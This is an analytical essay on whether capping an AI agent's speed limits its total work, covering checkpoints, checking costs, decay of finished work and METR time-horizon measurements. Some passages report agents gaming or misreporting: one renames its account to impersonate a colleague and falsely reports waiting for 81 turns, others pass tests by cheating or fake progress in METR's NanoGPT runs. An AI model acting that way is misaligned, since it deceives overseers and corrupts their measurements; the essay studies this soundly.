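Without checks, shorter pieces make success less likely, as the objection predicts. With checks, they cut the work tenfold or more, because a failure no longer destroys what came before it. Estimates elsewhere in the same economic argument support this. An 80-hour task costs about $11,700 in one piece and $5,100 in eight checked pieces, and agents trading separate services, each repeated until it works, would almost certainly complete a chain of ten. The objection therefore applies only to unchecked handovers. Even there, it depends on the hazard falling within a task, which Zhao showed the available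 data can't establish. If the hazard rises within a task, splitting helps without any checks.

The 80-hour estimate is optimistic for two reasons. First, pieces differ in difficulty, as whole tasks do. If the success rate is 90% on half of the pieces and 10% on the rest, the expected work rises to 222 hours. Second, checks miss some failures. If each check catches 90% of failures, eight checked pieces produce a fully correct result 47% of the time, compared with 35% for whole runs that get one check of the same quality at the end. If checks catch only half of the failures, the figures fall to 4% and 10%, so whole runs do better. The two methods are equally likely to produce a fully correct result when checks catch about 77% of failures.

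### What a check requires

In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty belief or data. Saving and restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues assessed that independent judges who read the overlooked evidence would have caught most of the faults, as would repeatedly checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world. A crash can also be mistaken for a result. In 45% of one group of runs, a content filter stopped the controlling agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

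Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless something outside the model, such as a test or a tool result, grounds the correction. Tests can also be too weak. A substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, came from weak test suites or from solutions that had leaked into training data. Model judges also do worse on long records, where an operator needs them most. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs. That favours checking short pieces as they come in over auditing a finished project. But in work without quick feedback, such as open-ended research, there may be nothing to check until late.

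The judge should make different mistakes from the worker. Two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same mistake, so the second copy's approval adds little. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds MAKER's design close to what its theory of reliable agent networks recommends, but the theory does not cover debates between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

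Whether work can be split into small enough pieces depends on the error-checking method as well as the task. Voting requires whole answers to match, and long answers rarely do. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, at p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 steps costs about 23,000 times as much. Tests and inspections allow much larger pieces because they don't require matching answers. Two quite different programs can pass the same test. Meyerson and colleagues treat it as an open question whether important tasks exist that nobody can divide finely enough, and results from real multi-agent projects have only partly settled it so far.

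A fresh agent can take over only if the record contains everything it needs. One line of text is enough for the Hanoi puzzle, but a software project needs far more. The record must also be kept intact. Gács (1986), who worked on reliable computation with failing parts, noted that stored information decays during a computation unless the system actively maintains it.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done in the world. In one run described by Wang and colleagues, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would have left the account renamed. A restored agent may also repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key, so that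 the receiving system ignores duplicates. But an agent rewrites its request each time, and the new wording may not match the old key. Such actions need a separate record of what the agent has already sent, or a person's approval.

### What checking costs

Where no automatic test exists, people have to check the work, and their time is expensive. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator for the economics of agents, starts from a cost of $0.22 per step, 80 steps per human-equivalent hour and $150 an hour for a skilled person. At those rates, a person would do the 40-hour task for $6,000, while an agent with a five-hour horizon would need 19.5 attempts on average, at a total computation cost of about $13,700.

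The economic argument also includes human reviewers, who spend a fifth of the task's length, or eight hours, checking each attempt. Their work costs about $23,400 in all, which brings the total to $37,200. Across the argument's range of plausible inputs, human checking makes up 45% to 70% of the cost. Even if computation were free, the reviewers alone would cost almost four times the $6,000 it costs to have a person do the job. With the same review effort, the agent's horizon would have to exceed 12 hours before checking alone cost less than $6,000.

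These figures are for whole runs. Eight five-hour pieces take 16 attempts on average. If each review still takes a fifth as long as the work, checking costs $2,400 and computation $1,400. At $3,800 in total, the agent is cheaper than a person. Very short pieces lose that advantage if the reviewer needs time to become familiar with the subject. If each review takes a full hour, one-hour pieces would cost about $8,400 in total, more than a person would cost. The best length is then around five to eight hours, close to the agent's horizon.

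The one-fifth figure is a rough assumption, and it matters a great deal. Automatic tests could check work in almost no time, while a legal opinion or an experimental design might take nearly as long to check as to produce.

### Why a slow agent is easier to check

A rate cap reduces how much work arrives each day, though each hour of work still needs as much checking. An agent working day and night at ten times human speed produces 87,600 human-equivalent hours of work a year. Reviewing a fifth of that would keep nearly nine people busy full-time. At human speed one reviewer is enough, and at a tenth of human speed the reviews take one person about a month each year.

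Pausing for review also delays a slow agent proportionally less. The fast agent finishes a piece of work that takes a person five hours in 30 minutes. If a person then needs an hour to review it, the agent is idle two thirds of the time, so its operator has a strong reason to skip the review. At a tenth of human speed, the same piece takes 50 hours and an hour's review adds 2%, so people can check everything a heavily capped agent does and hardly slow it down.

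Checks by other models use up some of the capped computation. Meyerson and colleagues point out that votes can run in parallel, so they improve reliability at extra cost but with little delay. Under a cap on the whole connected system, as Aguirre proposes, parallel votes share one allowance, and requiring a lead of four votes cuts the system to about a quarter of its speed. The slowdown factor grows only slightly with the length of the job. An operator could recover some of the speed by using a smaller model, as long as it makes few enough errors per step.

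Saved results also change the effect of calendar time. The table uses the 500-hour task from the previous section, with one fatal failure per 200 hours of work and one per 1,000 hours of calendar time. In the third column, the agent saves a correct result after every ten hours of work and restarts from the last one after a failure. Operators notice failures at once, and saving takes no time.

| Speed relative to a person | Restarting from nothing | Returning to the last save | No failures at all |
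|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 2.1 days | 2.1 days |
| 1 | 4 months | 21.5 days | 20.8 days |
| 0.1 | 137 years | 225 days | 208 days |

With regular saves, the slowest agent takes 8% longer than it would without failures. The speed cap still makes it a hundred times slower than the fastest agent, but no longer makes the task infeasible.

Saving takes time in practice, so the best interval between saves balances that time against the work lost to failures. If a save takes C hours of work and fatal failures occur at a rate of λ per hour of work, the extra work per hour is roughly C/L + λL/2 for an interval of L hours. The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost to failures, each of which destroys half an interval on average. The sum is smallest at L = √(2C/λ). With C = 1 hour, an agent at human speed should save about every 18 hours of work and loses 11% to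 saves and failures. At a tenth of human speed, where calendar failures are more frequent per hour of work, it should save about every 11.5 hours and loses 17%.

All of these figures assume that a calendar failure spoils only the piece in progress. But a saved result that was correct in March may be wrong by November because the software it depends on has changed. The slow agent's 225 days leave more time for this than the fast agent's two.

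## Upkeep as a ceiling on accumulated work

The best argument that a speed cap limits total work is that finished work goes out of date. An agent has to update its old work as the world changes, and the more it has built, the more time this takes. Eventually upkeep takes up all of its time, and a slower agent reaches that point with less finished work. This limit applies even if the agent never forgets anything or drifts from its goal.

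### A stock that loses value

Let S be the stock of finished work that is still useful, measured in the work-years a person would need to produce it. The agent adds r work-years a year. The upkeep rate d is the share of the stock that loses its value each year unless someone redoes it. The stock therefore changes by r − dS a year, and for an agent that starts from nothing it is

S(t) = (r/d) × (1 − e^(−dt))

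after t years. Growth stops when upkeep uses up all the new work, at S = r/d. Economists use the same equation for machinery that wears out. Applying it to AI agents is a simplification made for this question, not an established result.

An agent that works at human speed and never rests adds 4.4 work-years a year. If its work loses half its value every two years, the decay rate d is ln 2/2, or about 0.35 a year, and the ceiling on useful work is about 13 work-years. (Because the loss is continuous, a piece of work loses 29% of its value in the first year, not 35%.) After ten years the agent has done 44 work-years, of which about 12 are still useful. After a century, about 13 are useful.

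| Speed relative to a person | Ceiling if value halves every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 work-years | 126 | 316 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The ceiling is proportional to the speed cap, because d measures loss per calendar year and a slower agent does less work each year.

The ceiling matters most for projects whose parts must all be up to date at the same time. With a two-year half-life, an agent at human speed needs 4.5 years to finish a project of 10 work-years, compared with 2.3 years without decay. It never finishes a project of 13 work-years, because the oldest parts go out of date faster than it can add new ones. At a tenth of human speed, it cannot finish any project above 1.3 work-years.

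The ceiling limits how much finished work an agent can keep up to date, not how much work it does. The agent still does 4.4 work-years each year, and a customer who wants a steady service, such as answering letters, loses nothing. The rate r includes everyone on the project, so ten agents have ten times the ceiling of one. With the same half-life, one full-time human employee could also never keep more than 2.9 work-years up to date, and companies build larger things by hiring more people.

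### How fast finished work goes out of date

The size of the ceiling depends on d, which nobody seems to have measured for AI agents' work in general. The nearest economic evidence is about organisations that forget. A factory's unit costs usually fall as it makes more of a product, and economists long measured this experience as the factory's total past output. In models with forgetting, experience is instead last month's experience, less a fixed share, plus this month's output. This is the equation above in monthly steps.

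Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied a model in which accumulated knowledge can decay to American shipyards in the Second World War. They found that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly" and that hiring and firing explained little of the loss. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that costs at a maker of commercial aircraft did not always fall as total output grew, and that a model with forgetting fitted them much better. Only some of the firm's experience carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next.

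Researchers dispute how much the shipyards forgot. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from records in the US National Archives and estimated much slower forgetting than earlier work had reported. These studies show that accumulated experience can be lost, but they can't supply a value of d for an agent's output, because they measure know-how and S counts finished products.

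Software offers closer evidence. From the 1970s onwards, the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated laws of software evolution. One is that a program in real use must keep changing to remain satisfactory, and another is that each change makes it more complex unless someone works to simplify it. The first kind of loss builds up with calendar time, while the second builds up with the number of changes, so a slow agent, which makes fewer changes a year, accumulates it more slowly.

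*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. If a program stays in use for ten years and its upkeep costs the same every year, those shares correspond to upkeep rates of 0.15 to 0.40. The ceiling for an agent at human speed would then be 29 work-years at the lower rate and 11 at the higher. The ten-year life is an assumption, and a program that lasts twice as long needs only half the upkeep rate to reach the same share.

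These figures probably overstate the loss, because they count new features as maintenance. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab classified the commits (saved sets of changes) that later altered agent-written code in open-source projects. Bug fixes made up 36% of these commits, adaptation to a changed environment 12%, and improvements, including new features, 38%. The rest were tests, security work or unclear. Counting only fixes and adaptation would roughly halve the upkeep rate and double the ceiling.

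The same study followed 648,959 lines of code from the day 215 projects accepted them until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human developers' lines. These percentages count each contribution equally, whatever its size. The study had tracked the typical unchanged line for about seven months. At that pace, half of the agents' lines would change within about 15 months.

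Changed lines measure lost value only roughly, because renaming a variable counts as a change even though the code may be worth more afterwards. Code also changes more slowly as it ages. Between 8% and 12% of the agents' lines changed within the first two weeks, so extending the seven-month average into later years probably overstates the loss. A half-life of two years is a reasonable guess for software, but one year and five years are both hard to rule out.

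### When agents damage their own work

So far the loss of value comes from changes outside the project, but an agent can also make its own work harder to continue, for instance by breaking a feature that used to work. Suppose each hour of work, including repair work, creates c hours of repairs. An hour of new work then takes 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) hours in total, so net progress is r(1 − c). At c = 0.5 the agent spends half its time on repairs, and at c = 1 progress stops.

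A constant c slows fast and slow agents by the same factor, so it doesn't change the effect of a speed cap. The question is whether c rises as the project grows. Several groups tested this in 2026 by having coding agents build repeatedly on their own code.

In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. An agent wrote a program for the first checkpoint and then extended its own code as the requirements changed. In one problem, the agent first built a search tool for Python files, then had to make it handle more languages, match patterns in the structure of code and repair what it found. Only the code carried over from one checkpoint to the next, so an overfull context window can't explain a decline across checkpoints. The agents could not see the tests.

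None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the tests of the main functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5% during a problem, while the cost of each checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. If rework explained all of the extra cost, c would have reached about 0.55 by the end. Rework probably explains only part of it, because the agent also has more code to read at each new checkpoint. But agents also left many faults unrepaired, and the figure excludes the cost of repairing them.

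The code also got worse. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few complicated functions. Orlanski and colleagues call this concentration erosion. In one case a function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding near-identical branches instead of writing one shared routine. Agents' code was twice as eroded as code from 473 human-run projects. Its erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as the human code's did per sampled commit, though this comparison is loose because a checkpoint and a commit can be very different amounts of work. Instructions to avoid bloated code produced cleaner programs at the start but mostly did not slow the decline.

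*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Its score combines how much new functionality works with how little old functionality breaks. When agents started each milestone from the human developers' code, they scored over 80%. When they had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38%. Agents added features at a nearly steady pace, but they also broke existing features faster than they fixed them.

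Deng and colleagues fitted the running total of the scores with y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), where x is progress through the milestones. The curve has the same shape as the stock model, with milestones in place of years, and levels off at a. No project had more than 23 milestones, so the ceilings they project for longer runs are extrapolations.

The tests were too short for changes in the outside world to matter. Models averaged between 2 and 31 minutes per checkpoint in SlopCodeBench, and agents took 2 to 19 hours to work through a whole project in SWE-Milestone. The damage came from the agents' own changes, so a cap that made them ten times slower should leave them with much the same code.

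To add this kind of damage to the model, let c grow with the stock, so that c = gS. Progress stops when the remaining new work, r(1 − gS), only just covers the upkeep dS. The ceiling is then

S = 1/(g + d/r)

The formula has the same form as the one for average work before a fatal failure, with self-made damage replacing the agent's own errors and outside change replacing calendar failures. In the table below, outside change halves value every two years, and g is set to 0.02 for illustration. At that g, repairs alone would fill all of the agent's time at 50 work-years.

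| Speed relative to a person | Outside change only | Own damage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 work-years | 50 | 36 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 50 | 1.2 |

If the damage an agent causes were the only limit, a slow agent would eventually reach the same 50 work-years as a fast one. When outside change is included, the speed cap makes a large difference to the total, especially below human speed.

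### Whether the damage has to grow

Whether g is much above zero depends on how well someone checks the agent's work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 14 points when the tests from earlier changes also had to pass.

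Most of this loss came from faults already in the agent's own starting code. That code failed at least one earlier test in 68% of cases, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed all earlier tests, agents did as well as on the developers' code, with an estimated difference of 2.7 points in favour of their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). The agents never saw the hidden tests, but a company that adds tests for each new feature could require an agent to pass them all before moving on.

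That is encouraging for long projects, but three changes is a short sequence. Starting code that passed was also more common on easier tasks, although comparing both versions of the same task controls for much of this. Tests would miss the gradual loss of structure seen in SlopCodeBench until it caused something to fail. Pan and colleagues looked for signs that bulky or complicated agent code made the next task fail and found none, but this may not hold after a hundred changes.

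Results on longer sequences are mixed. The SWE-CI benchmark has 100 tasks, each covering on average 233 days of a real project's history, which agents work through in up to 20 rounds. One agent studies the failing tests and writes requirements, and another changes the code. Most of the 20 models broke working features in over three quarters of the tasks. Two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, breakages became more frequent in later rounds, though for 11 they also tended to become smaller. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that newer models from the same company always scored higher, so today's values of c and g may change.

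Evidence from real projects is divided on whether agents' code needs more repair than people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed agent and human code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Both kinds of code changed at similar overall rates, but agents' code received 46% more corrective work. Corrective work was also higher in months after agents had contributed a larger share of a project's code, which fits a c that grows with the stock. Projects that accepted more changes without review tended to need more repair.

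Rahman and colleagues had found that agents' and people's code was changed for similar reasons, with fixes making up 36% of the commits that altered agents' code and 33% of those that altered people's. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), reran five published study designs on one set of data, and in each, a single choice of method changed the result. Xia and Miller's finding on corrective work, for example, depended on how the researchers classified the purpose of a change. The follow-up found that code from agents that people supervise lasted at least as long as human code under almost every method. For Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, the result of that comparison depended on which statistics were used.

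Neither the experiments nor the field data show an agent reaching c = 1 when someone runs good tests and requires them to pass. The projected ceilings in SWE-Milestone suggest that, without such checks, an agent could get stuck after a few dozen milestones, however fast it works.

### Work that keeps its value

The ceiling exists only if all of the work decays. A correct mathematical proof remains correct, although a computer-checked version may need updating when the checking software changes. A published result stays available, even if later work makes it less interesting. Money keeps most of its value and can earn more. Access to an account or a computer system lasts until someone withdraws it, and may need no upkeep.

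Even a small durable share of work removes the ceiling, so the speed cap limits only how fast the stock of work grows. Suppose that 10% of the work of an agent at human speed never loses value and the rest halves in value every two years. After ten years the stock is about 15 work-years, of which 4.4 are permanent. After 50 years it is 33 and still growing by 0.44 a year. The model also treats the value of work as a sum, whereas a single proof or stolen password might matter more than years of ordinary output.

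Finished work can also pay for its own upkeep. The operator of an online shop, for example, can use its revenue to hire people to repair it. If each work-year of stock pays for *a* work-years of outside upkeep a year, the ceiling rises from *r*/*d* to *r*/(*d* − *a*), and there is no ceiling once *a* reaches *d*. With a two-year half-life, paying for half of the upkeep doubles the ceiling to 25 work-years. Paying for all of it costs about $104,000 a year for each work-year of stock, assuming skilled labour at $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year. Many projects would not earn that much, because it is a high return on work that would cost $300,000 to replace, but successful software can earn far more.

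Ordinary programs can do part of the upkeep. A script can install security updates every night, run the tests and undo any update that breaks something. An agent has to write the script and occasionally repair it, but running it takes a tiny fraction of the computation a language model needs.

People already do much of the upkeep on agents' code. In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made most of the later changes to it, under every counting method and tracking period in the study. Aguirre's limits on AI computation would not slow those developers, and operators could also give the upkeep to other agents, each with its own computing allowance.

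## Experiments that measure how long a task agents can finish

Many of the calculations so far use a 50% time horizon of about five hours, which comes from METR, the non-profit whose data Ord and Hamilton fitted. METR's experiments are the best-known evidence on the length of task an agent can finish, but they cover only hours of running time, and a rate cap matters most over months or years.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

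METR uses tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates, describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time.
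3. Software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, and the reviewers decide how to score them.
4. METR fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts its chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

This is the log-logistic curve that Ord compared with his own, a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Its formula is

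P(L) = 1/(1 + (L/T50)^β)

where L is the task length, T50 is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The 80% horizon is T50/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. A shallower slope widens the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. For operators who split work into short pieces, the 27 minutes may matter more.

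GPT-5's results depended on the task in the same way that Nguyen and Fithian found in repeated runs. Its horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes and horizons were doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for five of them.

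| Model | Release | First task set | Larger task set | Confidence interval, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old task set to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Most of that change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on which tasks METR chose.

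The larger task set soon became too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the hardest tasks take humans about 30 hours.

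METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its task set nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The set has few very long tasks, and their lengths are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

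Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new task set, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Press reports give a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for the best models. If both figures are right, the trend has continued at roughly the pace METR measured for models since 2024. However, the lengths of the longest tasks again rely on estimates of how long people would take.

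The update also includes work that needs judgment and gives little quick feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

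These results matter more for a project of several years than for one of several hours. Developers can train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which has worked well in coding and mathematics. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in the same way, and the consequences of a bad choice may take months to appear. An agent might therefore have a horizon of a working week on programming tasks and still be unable to direct a long project.

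### How little calendar time the tests contain

The runs behind METR's time-horizon estimates are short. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that a full evaluation of about 1,000 runs should in theory take only a day. An agent working at a tenth of human speed would need nearly 17 days to finish a task that takes a person 40 hours, and METR's results include no runs at that pace.

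The agent's environment also stays the same unless the agent changes it. The original METR paper listed this as a difference from real work, and also noted that the tasks involve no other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and few require the agent to make a limited resource last. In the formula for average work before failure, 1/(h + m/r), the calendar risk m must be close to zero in such tests. The measured horizons therefore depend almost entirely on h, and they can't show how much a slower agent would lose if its surroundings changed.

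The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Companies' records show a similar gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

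METR's definition of a task may be too strict for measuring total work, though. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because an operator could give them to many agents at once. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Such tasks are the right test of coherence, but the 1,000 problems are still 1,000 hours of work, and an agent that can never manage more than a few hours of debugging could solve problems like these for years.

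### Counting a cheat

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. When there are few long tasks, how METR scores such runs can greatly change the time horizon.

Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeding honestly three times, cheating once and failing twice. If the fitted curve has a slope of 1 and passes through this result, the horizon is 32 hours when the cheat counts as a success, 16 when it counts as a failure and 24 when reviewers discard the run. A real estimate uses many tasks, so one run would rarely matter this much, but an agent that often cheats on long tasks could produce a similar difference.

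Neither score fully measures coherence. If an agent cheats in the third hour of a 16-hour task, the run doesn't show whether it could have kept working for the other 13. Counting the run as a failure puts an agent that chose a shortcut in the same category as one that lost track of the task.

The harness also affects the result, though less than the choice of tasks. When METR moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in the old system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in the old system and 164 minutes in the new one, a difference well within the uncertainty. On the larger task set, three models had almost the same horizons in both systems.

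### Whose time the chart measures

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He accepts that METR is open about how unrealistic its tasks are, but thinks it should have given the most prominence to its results on messy tasks. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

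Witkin also suspects that the agents solved some tasks from memory. Most of the original tasks longer than a minute came from the HCAST collection, and about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. A model may have seen these during training, and could then finish a two-hour task in a few minutes by recalling the solution.

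A related criticism is that developers could train for the test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the tasks that take people a few hours have public descriptions. Most are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, so a company could create or buy similar training examples. METR keeps its newer tasks private where it can, but a small set is still easier to target than a large one.

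Witkin's strongest objection concerns the people whose completion times set the task lengths. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin considers bizarre in a study of how long people take. The original analysis used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task.

The pay scheme gave people less reason to work slowly than an hourly wage alone would have. Each successful person also received half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour earned $75 but could cost the fastest person a $300 bonus. Someone with no chance of being the fastest still had a reason to work slowly.

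If the human completion times were all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this kind of error in a reanalysis for which AI wrote nearly all the code. An error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

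The known biases also shift the estimates in different directions. METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because the people it timed had to learn each task from scratch. But METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

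Witkin's criticisms therefore give more reason to distrust a particular horizon than to doubt that horizons have grown. Anyone judging a rate cap needs to know both how long the horizon is and whether it has grown. If the horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, an operator who plans to check the work about once per horizon would check far too often or too rarely.

### When more spending stops paying

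In July 2026 METR published a measure that bears more directly on whether agents continue to produce results as they work longer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that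 failed.

Six AI models then worked on the contest on their own, starting from the 78th record. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on computation and operating costs. METR checked the results and found that the gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The agents tried several times to fake progress, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

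At the human rate, $3,300 buys a gain of 1.3%. If that horizon was Opus 4.8's, the model got most of its 1.5% from the first $3,300 and gained only about 0.2 percentage points from the other $6,700. A person would have gained about 2.7 points with that $6,700. These figures are rough because gains this small are hard to tell from noise, but they suggest that the agent's progress flattened well before its money ran out.

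That may happen because the agent has used up the ideas it could find, not because it has lost coherence. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he described most of them as parameter adjustments. Saving the work and starting again helps an agent recover from a mistake, but may do little for one that has run out of ideas.

This kind of ceiling depends on how much the agent spends, not on how fast it works. A rate-capped agent would reach the flat part of the curve later than an uncapped one, but after spending about as much, so the cap would delay the gains without reducing them. The ceiling also means that a capped agent working for ten years on a single narrow problem could produce far less than ten times its first year's results. On a list of separate jobs, though, the agent could move to the next one whenever progress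 slowed.

It is unclear how far this result extends, partly because the contest was already highly optimised and the remaining gains were hard to find. METR also measured agents working alone, although researchers usually use them as tools. The newer models did better than the older ones, and several stronger models came out too late to be included. The largest expenditure horizon is still a tiny fraction of the estimated $250,000 of human effort in the contest.

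### Extending the trend to months and years

No experiment has measured horizons of months, so claims about them extrapolate from the past trend. Under the economic argument about unreliable agents, introduced with the case for a coherence ceiling, agents would have an even chance of finishing a month-long plan in January 2029. The calculation starts from a five-hour horizon in early 2026 and assumes that it doubles every seven months. A working month is about 160 hours, or 32 times as long, so reaching it takes five doublings, or 35 months. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead, this would take 18 months, and the date would move to about August 2027.

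The reported working week would shorten the wait further. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of full-time work (160 hours) | 2 | Mid-2027 | January 2028 |
| One year of full-time work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten years of nonstop work at human speed (87,600 hours) | 11.1 | March 2030 | May 2033 |

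The last row shows how quickly an exponential curve extends beyond the evidence. Its 87,600 hours is nearly 3,000 times as long as the longest tasks in METR's set before November, which took people about 30 hours. The table's dates are when an agent would have an even chance of finishing, assuming the work is no harder for an agent than METR's tasks, apart from being longer.

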